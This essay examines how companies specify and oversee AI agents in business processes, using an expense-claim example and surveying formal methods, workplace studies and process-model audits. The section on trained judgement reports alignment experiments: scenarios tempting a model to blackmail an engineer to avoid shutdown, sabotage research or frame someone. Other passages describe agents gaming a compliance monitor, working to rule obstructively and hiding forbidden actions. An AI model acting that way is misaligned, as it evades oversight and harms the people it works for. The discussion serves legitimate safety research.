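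To fix this, the company must first add to the specification a fact about the trip, perhaps drawn from calendar and sales records, and then a norm that the mark must match that fact. Where it puts the norm matters. If it changes the traveller's goal to "an honest mark and an approval", best effort works as intended as long as approval is possible, because lying can never achieve the combined goal and honesty might. But if the documents are poor and the handler is certain to deny the claim, every strategy fails to achieve the goal. No strategy then strictly dominates another, so lying again counts as best effort.

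The norm works better as a limit on which strategies the agent may choose from. The definition of an agentic process allows this by letting a designer specify each agent's available strategies. The company can exclude dishonest strategies and let the agent choose the best of the rest. An agent facing certain denial would then have to accept it. This is a good argument for Calvanese and colleagues' view that goals and norms need separate treatment.

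De Giacomo and colleagues' model does not cover what an agent must do after it breaks a norm, so a company that needs to specify this would have to combine the model with a logic such as Governatori and Sadiq's.

### What the computation costs

In all three settings, finding a strategy is 2EXPTIME-complete in the size of the specification and goals, and in the explicit setting also in the size of the assumptions. In the worst case, the time needed for an input of size n grows roughly like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, which is about four billion when n is 5 and about 18 billion billion when n is 6, so faster computers help little. Looking for best-effort strategies instead of winning ones does not put the problem in a harder complexity class.

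Monitoring takes much less computation. Once a program has built the monitor, the time needed to check a claim grows only in proportion to the number of events in its history. The company has to do the heavy computation when it designs the process, and again whenever it changes the process or a goal. The finished monitor may also be very large.

Worst-case complexity can be a misleading guide to how hard a problem is in practice. The expense process has only seven events and one fact about documents, so a program could explore it completely. De Giacomo and colleagues note that synthesis for finite traces belongs to the same complexity class, yet its tools scale well in practice. They used infinite traces because the multi-agent results they needed did not yet exist for finite ones, and they expect finite traces to make the constructions considerably simpler. *Symbolic LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis*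 (De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu, 2023) compares several methods built from the same basic components and finds that how the components are combined significantly affects performance.

For a single agent, a long goal can be harder to compute with than a large process. *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* reports that the computation needed for best-effort synthesis grows doubly exponentially with the size of the goal, but only singly exponentially with the size of the domain, the model of what can happen. That suits companies that want short goals in a complicated setting. But nobody has shown that the multi-agent version works at the scale of a real purchasing or expenses department, and the 2026 paper contains no implementation or experiment.

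### What the agents must know

The model assumes perfect information, meaning that every agent sees the whole trace. The handler therefore knows whether the documents are good before assessing them, even though the assessment is meant to find that out. The model cannot represent a handler that misreads receipts, as an AI agent might, unless the designer separates the quality of the documents from the handler's belief about it. De Giacomo and colleagues leave the manager's goal open because managers use informal knowledge, but a strategy can depend only on what is in the trace. The manager's strategy therefore cannot use, for example, the manager's memory that Lena was at the office that week.

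The manifesto is more realistic on this point, since it allows for agents that see only part of what others do. Letier and van Lamsweerde had already made observation part of their test for whether an agent can realise a goal. Under this test, a company could not make the handler responsible for the goal "pay only for real customer trips", because the handler sees forms and receipts but not trips.

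Goals must also be formulas that are either true or false of a trace, so an approval in ten years satisfies Lena's goal as well as one tomorrow. KAOS and i* have soft goals, which can be met to a greater or lesser degree. Yu's meeting organiser wants scheduling to be quick and to take little effort, and Yu models how each option affects those aims. De Giacomo and colleagues list costs and incentives as future work. Until these are added, a designer who cares about speed has to choose a deadline, and one who cares about fairness has to specify which traces are fair.

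The list of actions is also closed. The traveller may choose between two marks or do nothing. An AI agent with access to email, files and a browser could split one claim into two, ask the handler for a favour, or edit a receipt. If no variable in the model represents these actions, neither synthesis nor monitoring covers them. For example, the model treats the quality of the documents as outside the traveller's control, so it leaves out both asking the hotel for a new receipt and forging one.

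A company can come close to a closed list of actions by giving the agent only a few typed ones, as in Palantir's Ontology. The results then apply much better, but the agent loses some of the flexibility that made it attractive. With open-ended tools, a proof about strategies covers only the actions that someone modelled.

### Eliciting, running and internalising frames

Calvanese and colleagues present the manifesto as a call for research and list several problems they have not solved. One is how to obtain frames. They suggest extending existing languages with norms, having language models draft frames from written text, and inferring rules from the records of well-behaved agents. To infer rules from records, somebody must first decide which agents behaved well. If the company selected them by looking for claims that passed every step, it would include the travellers who avoided the handler,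 and their habit could become part of the frame.

Other proposals reduce the amount of formal writing or change its form. Azarijafari, Mich and Missikoff (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Declarative Agentic AI in Business Process Analysis*, also make agents, goals and objects explicit, and generate workflows from the resulting knowledge base. *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* (2026) has agents draw on a shared store of policies, procedures, process models and past experience. People govern this store. It is easier to start with because companies already have most of its contents, but it provides no proof that an agent's strategy stays within the frame.

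Running frames on real data is another open problem. Calvanese and colleagues want frames to work with technology that large organisations already use, and they consider explanations essential because the norms are complex and the data extensive. For example, an expenses clerk who receives an alarm needs to know which claim, decision and rule triggered it, not only that no allowed strategy fits the history. Liability is also unresolved, because blaming the agent that made the last move does not settle it. The manifesto leaves open whether the fault lies with the developer, the model's provider, the organisation that imposed the frame, or the way several agents interacted.

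Calvanese and colleagues also ask how to make agents use and value a frame, not just have access to it. They propose rewards that make compliance worthwhile for the agent, as pay and recognition can for employees, but acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to design them. Any such reward requires a measure of compliance. If compliance is measured only by the monitor's output on the trace, an agent that relabels trips earns the full reward, and training would reinforce the relabelling.

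They also expect agents to learn over time which parts of a frame are useful and which parts they might give less priority without violating safety or company policy. This is reasonable for advice about working efficiently but risky for norms, because an agent judges usefulness by its goal. A traveller with poor documents, for example, would not find the document check useful.

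## Relying on written policy and judgement

Every approach so far requires someone to settle in advance what counts as an approval, a customer trip or a good receipt. Supporters of the fifth view doubt that anyone can do this well enough. They would give Agent 7 the expense policy in ordinary language, explain the reasons for it, and rely on a well-trained model to apply it to each claim. Their case rests partly on what language models can now do and partly on older research that observed how people worked and compared it with the official procedures.

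### Plans as resources for action

In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985), a Xerox report that became a book in 1987, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman argued that people use plans as a resource when they act, but that plans do not determine what they do. Much AI research at the time treated a plan as a kind of program that a person forms and then executes. Suchman's counterexample was someone about to canoe through rapids, who may plan to keep left, pass between two large rocks and then work back to the right. Once in the water, the canoeist responds to the current. The plan is useful if it puts the canoe in a good position for that.

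Her main evidence came from filming pairs of people using a photocopier with an on-screen help system. Its designers had given it a plan for each copying job, and it tracked users' progress only through events the machine could sense, such as a button press. It had no access to their conversation about what an instruction meant. If they misunderstood an instruction but did something that matched an expected step, the system continued without detecting the mistake. A company that learns about trips only from a field on the expense form is limited in much the same way.

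Suchman concluded that fixing the meaning of instructions in advance is intractable, because their meaning depends on the situation and nobody can list everything about a situation that might matter. A handler who must check that receipts are "complete" has to work out what that requires for a faded parking ticket, and again for a hotel bill that covers two guests.

Bowers, Button and Sharrock (1995), in *Workflow From Within and Without*, found a similar gap in a printing organisation that had installed a workflow system. The printers had their own ways of keeping work moving, such as starting a job they knew was coming before its paperwork arrived, or helping out on each other's machines. The system imposed a different order and disrupted the shopfloor. Staff accommodated it by, for instance, doing a job their own way and entering the steps afterwards. The organisation kept the system anyway,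 because its contract obliged it to account for its services. Bowers and colleagues concluded that workflow systems are often technologies for accountability, and that designers should take the need for accountability seriously.

The study of the printers raises a problem for monitoring agents through traces. When staff enter the steps afterwards, the log shows the official order, regardless of the order in which they did the work. Software that logs each call as the agent makes it avoids most of this problem. But an agent that ticks a box marked "receipts checked" can still make the record match the official procedure when the work did not, as the printers did.

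### Working to rule

Employees sometimes use the gap between rules and actual work to put pressure on their employer. In a work-to-rule, they do exactly what the rulebook requires, and the work slows down or stops. For example, a train driver might carry out every prescribed inspection in full and report each trivial defect before moving off.

In 1972, British railway unions worked to rule and banned overtime. The Court of Appeal held that the workers were breaching their employment contracts even while they obeyed the rulebook. It relied on a duty that was not in the rulebook, which forbade employees to apply the rules in a wholly unreasonable way in order to disrupt the railway.

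In a work-to-rule, employees protest by following every written rule in a way that defeats the rules' purpose. Agent 7 could behave the same way without intending to protest. It might return a claim because a bus ticket lacks the passenger's name, ask for the paper original of an invoice that existed only as an email, and take the full ten days allowed for each decision. A monitor that checks the Declare constraints would accept the resulting traces.

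Work-to-rule is limited evidence against written rules, though. The workers choose the most obstructive reading of each rule, and an overtime ban adds further delays. Willing employees keep the trains running with the same rulebook, even though it is incomplete. Supporters of trained judgement hope to produce a model that reads a policy as those employees do.

### The Coordinator

In the 1980s, Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores built software to handle the commitments people make to each other in office work, which procedures usually leave out. *A Language/Action Perspective on the Design of Cooperative Work* (Winograd, 1987) describes this software, a messaging program called the Coordinator. A user who started a conversation labelled the message by its purpose, such as a request or an offer. The recipient of a request got a menu of replies, which included promising, declining and making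 a counter-offer. The program then kept track of who had promised what, and by when. It did not interpret the messages, because users had already done so by picking labels.

Dietz's DEMO uses nearly the same pattern of requests and promises, but an analyst applies it once, when studying the firm, whereas the Coordinator's users had to apply it themselves every time they wrote a message.

Suchman objected in *Do Categories Have Politics?* (1993) that basing software on speech-act theory brings "an agenda of discipline and control" over what people in an organisation do. She described the Coordinator as an attempt to build a system for keeping account of people's intentions. Suppose the handler tells Lena, "I'll try to look at it this week." Both understand that this is friendly and commits the handler to very little, and they can settle later how firm it was. With the Coordinator, the handler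 must decide at once whether it is a promise, and the system keeps a record of the answer, which a manager can count.

Winograd (1994) replied that Suchman had misunderstood how people use such a theory. He distinguished comprehensive formal models of behaviour from formal structures for communicating and keeping records. He argued that labelling messages, like following accounting procedures, enforces a uniformity that large, dispersed organisations need because their members cannot clear up every vague message in person. Suchman's response, *Speech Acts and Voices* (1995), starts from the premise that people who design systems for cooperative work are also designing organisational life. If so, Winograd's distinction only partly answers her objection, since a structure that merely records promises can still change what people are willing to say.

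Winograd's argument is stronger for AI agents than for office workers, because an agent cannot go to someone's desk to ask what they meant, and it can label thousands of its own messages with little effort. Suchman's objection still applies to the people who deal with the agent. If Agent 7 labels the handler's "I'll try" as a promise due on Friday and reports it as overdue on Monday, the handler faces the discipline she described over a label they never chose. A company could avoid this by having agents label their own messages and ask before labelling anyone else's.

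### Explaining the policy to the model

The best-known written policy for a model to interpret is Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, a long description of the values and behaviour that the company wants from its Claude models. Anthropic publishes the document and uses it in training. The company treats it as the final authority on what Claude should be like, but admits that Claude's behaviour might not always match it. An employer that uses Claude still has to supply its own expense policy, and the training is supposed to give Claude the judgement to apply it.

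An earlier version of Anthropic's constitution for its models was a list of separate principles. When Anthropic introduced the new one in January 2026, it wrote that it needs to explain to models why it wants them to behave in certain ways, because they have to apply broad principles in unfamiliar situations. Anthropic compares this with trusting experienced senior professionals to use their judgement instead of following a rigid checklist.

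The expense policy shows how knowing the reason for a rule helps an agent. If Agent 7 knows only that every claim needs an itemised receipt, it will reject the bus ticket and approve an itemised receipt for a day at a theme park. If it also knows that the company wants receipts to avoid paying for private spending, it can accept the ticket and ask about the theme park. Someone could write both exceptions into the rule, but the next unusual receipt would need another exception.

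Comparing the model to a senior professional overstates the grounds for trusting it. Companies trust a senior accountant partly because they have watched her work for years and because she could lose her licence. Better judgement would not let a company hold the model responsible. An article in Lawfare makes a related objection to Anthropic's language about Claude being a good person, arguing that it distorts what the model is while making it easier to trust.

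Anthropic concedes that relying on judgement comes "at some expense of predictability, transparency, and evaluability", and it keeps a few hard constraints that Claude should never break. It thinks clear rules make most sense when errors would have severe consequences, when individual judgement may not be robust enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would give people a reason to manipulate the model.

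By those criteria, the ban on approving one's own claim should be a fixed rule. Employees have money at stake and can write a persuasive explanation for any exception, and the company loses little if a second person must review the claim. Judgement is better suited to deciding whether a €240 hotel room was reasonable during a trade fair. A company that followed Anthropic's own advice would therefore combine the fifth view with one of the others, at least for payments.

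### Whether trained judgement carries over

A policy that relies on judgement is only useful if the judgement is also sound in cases training did not include. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested this at Anthropic with three "honeypots", fictional scenarios that offer a model a tempting chance to misbehave. In one, the model reads a company's email, learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair, and can blackmail him. The other two offer chances to sabotage research and to frame someone for a crime.

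The researchers thought older Claude models failed these tests because nearly all their safety training consisted of ordinary chat without tools. In an unfamiliar scenario, a model fell back on what it had learned from its original training text, which includes plenty of science fiction about dangerous AI. The obvious remedy was to train it on thousands of similar scenarios in which the assistant resists the temptation. This helped surprisingly little, as the results for Claude Sonnet 4 show. The amounts are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words:

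| Additional training | Amount | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, in which the assistant behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, in which it also reasons about its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The last row is the most important for the fifth view. The model was trained only on conversations in which it advised people about their problems, but it was tested as an agent with a problem of its own. It still did as well as a model trained on 28 times as much material that resembled the test, and better on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour. The result depended heavily on the quality of the advice. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution, and when Kutasov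 and colleagues left out that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

In separate experiments, models were trained on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AIs behave well. Training on a large set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not written to target blackmail. The benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

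*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) suggests why such documents matter. Li, Wichers and colleagues trained models on documents discussing a written specification before giving them examples of good behaviour. Two models given identical examples could learn different values, depending on the specification. This is close to Suchman's point about instructions. An example of good behaviour fits many possible principles, and the documents influence which of them the model learns.

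None of these experiments tested whether a model applies an ordinary company policy sensibly, and a model that has learned not to blackmail anyone may still be careless with receipts. Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with older models from the small and middle tiers of Anthropic's range, and they do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards if its training encouraged that. Relabelling a trip to get a claim paid is much closer to exploiting a flawed reward than to blackmail, so the results give the least assurance about the kind of misbehaviour that matters most in the expense process.

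Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), a colleague at Anthropic, gave a less encouraging assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reported that Claude and other AI systems had directed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and had tried to cover up forbidden actions.

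The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Lindsey describes what often happens and *Teaching Claude Why* identifies some methods that did better. That work also found that training a model on cases like the test can hide a problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained this way, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. An employer usually cannot tell which kind of training produced a model's good behaviour, and a perfect score on familiar claims could come from either. It should therefore test an expenses agent on claims quite unlike the examples in its own policy.

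### What the formalists reply

Supporters of formal models could still object that a company cannot inspect judgement the way it inspects a rule. When the decision table in the expense process approves a claim, an auditor can see that rule 3 applied and which three values it used. But if Agent 7 approved the claim on its own judgement, the auditor has the agent's explanation, which may not be the real reason. The problem may be getting worse. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

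Judgement can also vary between runs. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and small differences in how a claim is written can change the result. Lena and Omar might submit equivalent claims and get different decisions, which is unfair even if each decision is defensible. This variation also gives employees a reason to resubmit rejected claims. If an agent wrongly approves a certain kind of invalid claim one time in ten, and its decisions are independent, someone who submits the claim up to five times has a 41% chance of getting the money. Human handlers vary as well, but they tend to remember a claim they rejected yesterday. The company could give the agent a record of earlier attempts, or limit resubmissions with a Declare constraint.

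The formalists' strongest point concerns what a company can establish before the agent acts. A model checker can go through every trace that a formal process allows and prove that none of them pays an unapproved claim. For an agent that applies a prose policy, the company can only run tests, and tests support much weaker conclusions. If the agent makes an error on a fraction p of claims, the chance that it gets n independent test claims right is:

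```
(1 − p)ⁿ
```

An agent that errs on 1% of claims has a less than 5% chance of passing 299 tests without an error. So about 300 tests without an error are good evidence that the agent errs on fewer than one claim in a hundred. To show that it errs on fewer than one in ten thousand, the company would need about 30,000 tests without an error. These results hold only if future claims resemble the test claims, and some won't, because employees who learn what the agent accepts will adjust their claims to match.

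A company can have each action reviewed before the agent carries it out, but it then has to rely on the reviewer's judgement. If the reviewer is a second language model, its judgement is open to the same doubts as the first one's, and in the SOPBench experiment most of the permitted tasks went unfinished with such a reviewer. A human reviewer is easier to hold responsible, but few companies would buy an agent if they had to check everything it does.

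The formal approach, however, guarantees only the order of the steps, not Agent 7's judgement within them. Whichever approach the company prefers, it has to rely on tests and training to be confident that the agent reads a hotel bill correctly.

### Models and their interpreters

The case against formal models mixes two claims. The stronger one is that nobody can usefully model work, because people improvise and no description captures what they do. The weaker one is that someone or something must always decide how a model's terms apply to the case at hand.

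Suchman's argument supports the weaker claim, because the canoeist's plan is useful even though it does not steer the canoe. The printers showed that one particular description was a poor guide to their work, and that their employer needed it for another reason. They did not prove that their work was impossible to describe, since Bowers and colleagues described the printers' methods in some detail.

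Kjeld Schmidt, a researcher on cooperative work who acknowledges a large debt to Suchman, thinks some of her propositions generalise too far. He accepts that many studies have discredited the idea that formal procedures simply determine what people do. But some procedures are like maps, which people consult as they see fit, while others are more like scripts, which people follow step by step. An airline checklist is a script. The crew do not have to work out which switches to set before take-off, because other people have already done so under calmer conditions. A pilot still needs training to understand each item and to recognise situations the checklist was not written for.

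The weaker claim is therefore compatible with every formal approach in the earlier sections. It also explains why those approaches look more practical now than they did in the 1980s. Software at the time could not interpret a term like "complete receipt", so designers had to define it exactly or leave the work to a person. Designers can now write "Check that the receipts are complete" in a BPMN task and let a language model interpret it, while the engine controls what happens next.

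Opponents of formal models have to show that the interpreter is good enough to work without one, which goes beyond the weaker claim. The evidence on trained judgement does not yet support that for payments. The evidence is more persuasive for work in which mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse, such as drafting a reply to an employee asking why her claim is late.

Rules also differ in how often someone has to interpret them. An engineer can decide once which change in the database counts as an approval, and software can then enforce "no payment before approval" on every claim. "Expenses must be reasonable" needs interpretation each time. A company can roughly gauge how much interpretation a rule needs by giving the same twenty claims to several experienced handlers. If they nearly always agree, and can say which recorded facts they used, an engineer can probably formalise the rule.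 If they disagree, a formula will still produce consistent decisions, but those decisions will reflect the view of whoever wrote it.

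## How formal business models have fared in practice

A company that wants to direct Agent 7 with a process model will probably start from one it already has. Someone may have drawn it years ago to plan a software installation or satisfy an auditor, and perhaps nobody has checked it against how the work is done since. Firms usually keep their models confidential, so researchers know them mainly from a few collections available for study.

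### Errors in process models

The best-known collection is the SAP reference model, which the German company SAP made to guide the installation of its business software. The version from 2000 contains 604 event-driven process chains (EPCs), diagrams in an older notation whose connectors work much like BPMN's gateways. In *Detection and Prediction of Errors in EPCs of the SAP Reference Model*, Mendling, Verbeek and colleagues (2007) applied a lenient version of the soundness test to them. A model passed if each of its parts belonged to at least one run that finished cleanly, even if other runs got stuck. At least 34 models (5.6%) failed. One failed model, for creating quality certificates, splits the work into parallel paths and then merges them as if they were alternatives, the same mistake that would make the expense process pay twice. The collection's only travel-management model passed,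 despite having 16 connectors.

*On the Correlation between Process Model Metrics and Errors* (Mendling, Neumann and van der Aalst, 2007) applied the full soundness test to the same 604 models and found errors in 126 of them, or 20.9%, a much higher share than the earlier study had found. The earlier study had used the lenient test because people often draw EPCs to show the expected course of events and leave out exceptions. An employee reading such a diagram can usually tell which route can't be completed, but a workflow engine can't, so the higher figure is more relevant to a company that plans to execute its diagrams.

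Error rates varied widely between collections, all of which practitioners had drawn:

| Collection | Models | With errors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAP reference model | 604 | 126 | 20.9% |
| German service-sector project | 381 | 37 | 9.7% |
| Austrian financial-sector project | 935 | 31 | 3.3% |
| Three consulting companies | 83 | 21 | 25.3% |
| Total | 2,003 | 215 | 10.7% |

The models with errors had 43 nodes on average, compared with 18 for those without. More than half of the models with at least 48 nodes had errors. The financial models had the lowest error rate and were the most structured, meaning that their splits and joins mostly came in matching pairs.

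Dirk Fahland and colleagues later checked 735 industrial models from financial services, telecommunications and other fields, and found roughly half of them unsound. Each check took a few milliseconds. *Instantaneous, Comprehensible, and Fixable Soundness Checking of Realistic BPMN Models* (Kräuter, Stünkel and colleagues, 2024) reports that such errors are still common, and presents a tool that checks a BPMN diagram in under half a second and suggests corrections. Since checking is so fast, the errors probably persist because they do little harm in a drawing that only people read.

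A program can locate the mismatch in the certificate model, but only someone who knows the work can decide whether to change the split or the merge, and the right choice may differ between two companies that use the same blueprint. The tests also don't show whether a model describes the work accurately, so a model of an expense process that the company abandoned in 2015 can still be sound.

### How much of BPMN people use

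In *How Much Language Is Enough?*, zur Muehlen and Recker (2008) analysed 120 BPMN diagrams and found that modellers regularly used less than 20% of the vocabulary. The average diagram had nine different kinds of symbol, and two diagrams with that many typically shared only four or five. Some symbols did not appear in any diagram.

A column on BPMInstitute.org, *How Much BPMN Do You Need?*, argued that frequency is the wrong standard for deciding which symbols matter, because analysts need some of the rarer ones to describe how a process handles exceptions. The column also advertised the site's BPMN training, but the argument is sound. *We Still Don't Know How Much BPMN Is Enough* (zur Muehlen and Recker, 2013) compares the distribution of symbols to that of words in ordinary language, where a few words account for most usage. That comparison is consistent with the column's argument, since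 contracts need words that are rare in everyday speech.

For a company with an AI agent, the symbols that modellers leave out of a diagram matter more than the number of symbols in the standard. A diagram with tasks, arrows and a few diamonds covers the ordinary expense claim. It doesn't show what happens when an employee withdraws a claim halfway through or the handler takes three weeks over it, although BPMN has symbols for both. The modeller had little reason to add these cases because the staff who used the diagram already knew how to handle them, but they are where an agent needs the most guidance.

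### Semantic process management and enterprise architecture

From 2006 to 2009 the European Union funded SUPER, a research project that tried to combine process models with ontologies. Its researchers wrote ontologies for the main process notations, so that a program could search a company's processes by meaning and find software services to carry out the steps. SAP, IBM and several telecommunications companies took part. The approach never became a normal part of process software. In BPMN 2.0, released two years after the project ended, task names are still free text.

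A likely reason is that annotation took a lot of work. Someone had to link every task in every diagram to the right concept before anyone could search for it, and that person seldom benefited from the search. Language models can now do much of this work, although someone still has to check the links.

Enterprise architecture has spread much more widely, but often in name only. The researcher Svyatoslav Kotusev studied an organisation whose architects officially used TOGAF and found that they did not follow its main prescriptions. In his wider research, the useful documents were separate and fairly modest, such as a one-page vision that executives could discuss or a short outline of a proposed system. Organisations rarely got much from the comprehensive descriptions of their present and future state that the frameworks recommend.

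A company's architecture is hard to use as an agent's specification because the parts people actually use leave a lot out. Those parts exist to support conversations between people, who can ask about what is missing.

### The Defense Department's architecture

The US Defense Department has made one of the most expensive attempts to model an organisation. By July 2005 it had spent nearly four years and $318 million on an architecture for its roughly 4,700 business systems. Randolph Hite of GAO called the result "incomplete, inconsistent and not integrated", according to Nextgov's *GAO report says Defense business EA has ‘limited utility’* (2005).

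Congress had meanwhile given the architecture legal force, and few enterprise models have had such strong backing. A law for the 2005 fiscal year bars the department from committing money to a business system costing more than $1 million unless an official certifies that the system complies with the architecture.

The sanction led the department to review and certify more than 1,200 systems, with about $6.8 billion in funding, for fiscal year 2013. But GAO's *DOD Business Systems Modernization* found that year that the department had not validated the claims of compliance for individual systems. By then the department had spent at least $379 million on the architecture over more than ten years. By 2019 it could show that it was reviewing the claims, but in 2023 GAO still found gaps in its guidance on how officials should establish that systems meet the requirements, and warned that decisions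 could be based on a "check the box" exercise.

For a later report with the same title, GAO's *DOD Business Systems Modernization* (2015), auditors surveyed all 24 managers of the military departments' system portfolios. The managers rated how well the architecture achieved the purposes Congress had set:

| Purpose | Effective | Neither | Ineffective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply with all applicable laws | 50% | 25% | 17% |
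| Guide the introduction of compatible systems | 38% | 29% | 29% |
| Produce timely and reliable information | 25% | 25% | 33% |
| Measure performance and costs | 21% | 25% | 33% |
| Constrain the introduction of compatible systems | 13% | 58% | 13% |

Only three of the 24 managers thought the architecture achieved the last purpose, which is the closest to what a specification has to do. Some managers commented that reviewing the architecture was overwhelming and that it was separate from the rest of their work. The obstacles they named included the software for checking compliance (79%) and frequent changes to the architecture (75%). Frequent changes are hard to avoid, because a model of an organisation becomes wrong if it isn't updated when the organisation changes.

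These are the opinions of people who had to do the paperwork, and the architecture also had some successes. One manager reported saving $10 million a year after a single military housing system replaced several others, and another reported saving $11.5 million by retiring 48 systems. Officials also turned down two proposed systems, partly because architecture reviews showed that existing ones could do the job. All of these savings came from finding duplicates, which requires a reasonably complete list of systems and what they do, but not a model precise enough to control them.

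The department has since started to rebuild the architecture around specific questions that its offices want answered. According to GAO's *IT Systems Annual Assessment*, the department planned to publish a guidebook by September 2024 but was still working on it in March 2025. *DOD Systems Modernization* (January 2026) repeated GAO's advice to use the architecture to look for duplication and overlap.

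### What event logs show

In conformance checking, a company compares a model with an event log, a collection of traces recorded by its computer systems, to find out whether the model matches the work. The usual method lines up a trace with a run that the model allows, so that as few events as possible appear in only one of the two, and counts those events.

Suppose the model allows only "submit, approve, pay", and the company paid a claim before approving it. One of the cheapest alignments is:

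```
Trace:   submit   –         pay   approve
Model:   submit   approve   pay   –
```

The model's run has an approval that the trace lacks at that point, and the trace has one at the end that the model does not allow, so the cost is 2. A common measure of fit compares this cost with the worst possible one, in which nothing lines up:

```
fitness = 1 − cost / (events in the trace + events in the model's shortest run)
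        = 1 − 2 / (3 + 3)
        ≈ 0.67
```

Other claims compare with it as follows:

| Trace | Cost | Fitness |
|---|---|---|
| submit, approve, pay | 0 | 1.00 |
| submit, call hotel, approve, pay | 1 | 0.86 |
| submit, pay | 1 | 0.80 |
| submit, pay, approve | 2 | 0.67 |

A claim that nobody approved scores better than one approved late, because the measure counts differences from the process model regardless of how much they matter. A company can give more weight to a missing approval, but then it has to decide how serious each deviation is, because the process model doesn't contain that information.

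Public logs show how varied routine work can be. For a research contest in 2019, Boudewijn van Dongen of Eindhoven University of Technology published the purchasing records of a multinational paint and coatings company based in the Netherlands. The log covers 251,734 purchase order items and about 1.6 million events. The items followed 11,973 different sequences of activities, called variants, an average of one for every 21 items.

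Many of the variants are harmless, so their number does not show that the company's purchasing was chaotic. An order for a year's rent can be a single item with twelve monthly receipts and twelve invoices. If the only rule is that the number of invoices may never exceed the number of receipts so far, those 24 events can occur in 208,012 permitted sequences. Logistics services can generate hundreds of receipts for one item. A process diagram that listed every permitted sequence would be useless here, but a one-line declarative constraint covers them all.

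Some apparent deviations are just data errors. The log has a few events dated 1948, long before the company could have entered them in this system, so a conformance checker would report that an invoice arrived decades before the order.

Travel claims are fairly regular. In 2020 van Dongen published logs of such claims from his own university, where employees need a permit before an international trip but not before a domestic one. The 10,500 domestic claims followed 99 variants, or distinct sequences of steps, and the 6,449 international claims followed 753. A readable diagram could cover most of the domestic process. For the international process, a company would get more from specifying a few essential rules, such as approval before payment, and leaving the rest open.

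### When a deviation is a fault

Once a company has found a real deviation, it still has to decide whether anyone did something wrong. For example, an employee may have entered a purchase order after the supplier sent its invoice. An employee who called a plumber at night because a pipe had burst can leave the same records as one who bought from a friend and created the order afterwards to avoid the approval.

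In a 2014 review of research on workarounds, Steven Alter found that some researchers treated workarounds as creative and necessary, while others treated them as hazards, resistance or a façade of compliance. Each description fits some cases, so it makes little sense to judge workarounds in general.

A better approach is to judge a deviation by the purpose of the step. The deviation is a sensible repair if a colleague can later find out what happened, and if the employee achieved the purpose in another way or the purpose did not apply. Hiring the plumber at night passes if the employee told a manager the next morning. An order created to hide that the employee bought from a friend fails, because the approval existed to prevent such purchases.

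Hospital staff sometimes work around the procedures built into their software. Many hospitals use barcodes when giving medicines. A nurse scans the patient's wristband and the drug, and the software warns the nurse if they do not match the doctor's order. In a 2008 study of these systems at five hospitals, Ross Koppel and colleagues found 15 types of workaround and 31 types of cause, including smudged barcodes, flat batteries and wristbands that patients had soaked or chewed. Nurses overrode the software's alerts for 10.3% of medications.

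Some nurses kept copies of patients' barcodes on doorframes or on their own belts and scanned those. The record then showed a correct scan, although nobody had checked who was in the bed. If a patient's wristband was unreadable, a nurse might instead ask for the patient's name and date of birth and override the alert. This confirms the patient's identity, as the scan was meant to do, but a conformance check would flag the override and pass the doorframe scan.

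A company that wants to learn from deviations should therefore make exceptions easy to report honestly. If overrides count against the people who make them, they will find workarounds that hide the deviations.

### Models that software enforces

The barcode systems are also among the best-documented successes of an enforced workflow. Eric Poon and colleagues had observers watch nurses give medicines at a Boston hospital while it was introducing a barcode system. Excluding errors of timing, the observers found errors in 11.5% of cases on units without the system and 6.8% on units with it, a reduction of about two-fifths. Errors in copying out doctors' orders disappeared because the software transmitted the orders directly.

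This is better evidence than an event log, because the observers watched the work as well as examining the records. An enforced check can prevent many errors even if staff sometimes work around it, but the two studies covered different hospitals, so they cannot show how much harm the workarounds did.

Business software enforces similar rules for payments. In SAP's system, a company can mark a supplier's bank details as sensitive. If an employee changes them, the software blocks payments to that supplier until a second person confirms the change. This stops a simple fraud in which an employee redirects a payment to their own account. The rule requires only a record of who changed the field and who confirmed it, not a model of the company's purchasing.

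The paint company's purchasing worked much the same way. For some items, employees could enter an invoice before the goods arrived, but the system blocked payment until someone recorded the delivery. Because the software controlled payment, employees could complete the steps in thousands of different sequences.

DCR graphs have extended this approach to whole cases. The Danish software firm Exformatics used them in a system for a foundation that gives grants to lawyers and architects. The supplier KMD later built them into WorkZone, a case-management system used by Danish public authorities. A caseworker sees which activities are possible and which are still due, and chooses among them. When the rules change, an engineer can add or remove a relation without redrawing the process.

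Most published accounts of these deployments come from people who helped develop the technology. The accounts are good evidence that real casework can run on DCR graphs, but weak evidence that using the graphs improves case outcomes.

### What the successes share

The successful models are narrow. Each covers one payment, one dose of medicine or one kind of case, and depends on events that software records as part of the work. The same software applies the model's rules, so people don't have to consult a diagram and remember to follow it.

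The Defense Department's architecture had none of these features. It was supposed to cover every business system in one of the world's largest organisations, and for years officials asserted compliance without anyone checking the individual claims. The SAP reference model recorded events only on paper. SUPER was meant to support execution, but companies first had to describe their processes in a new set of ontologies.

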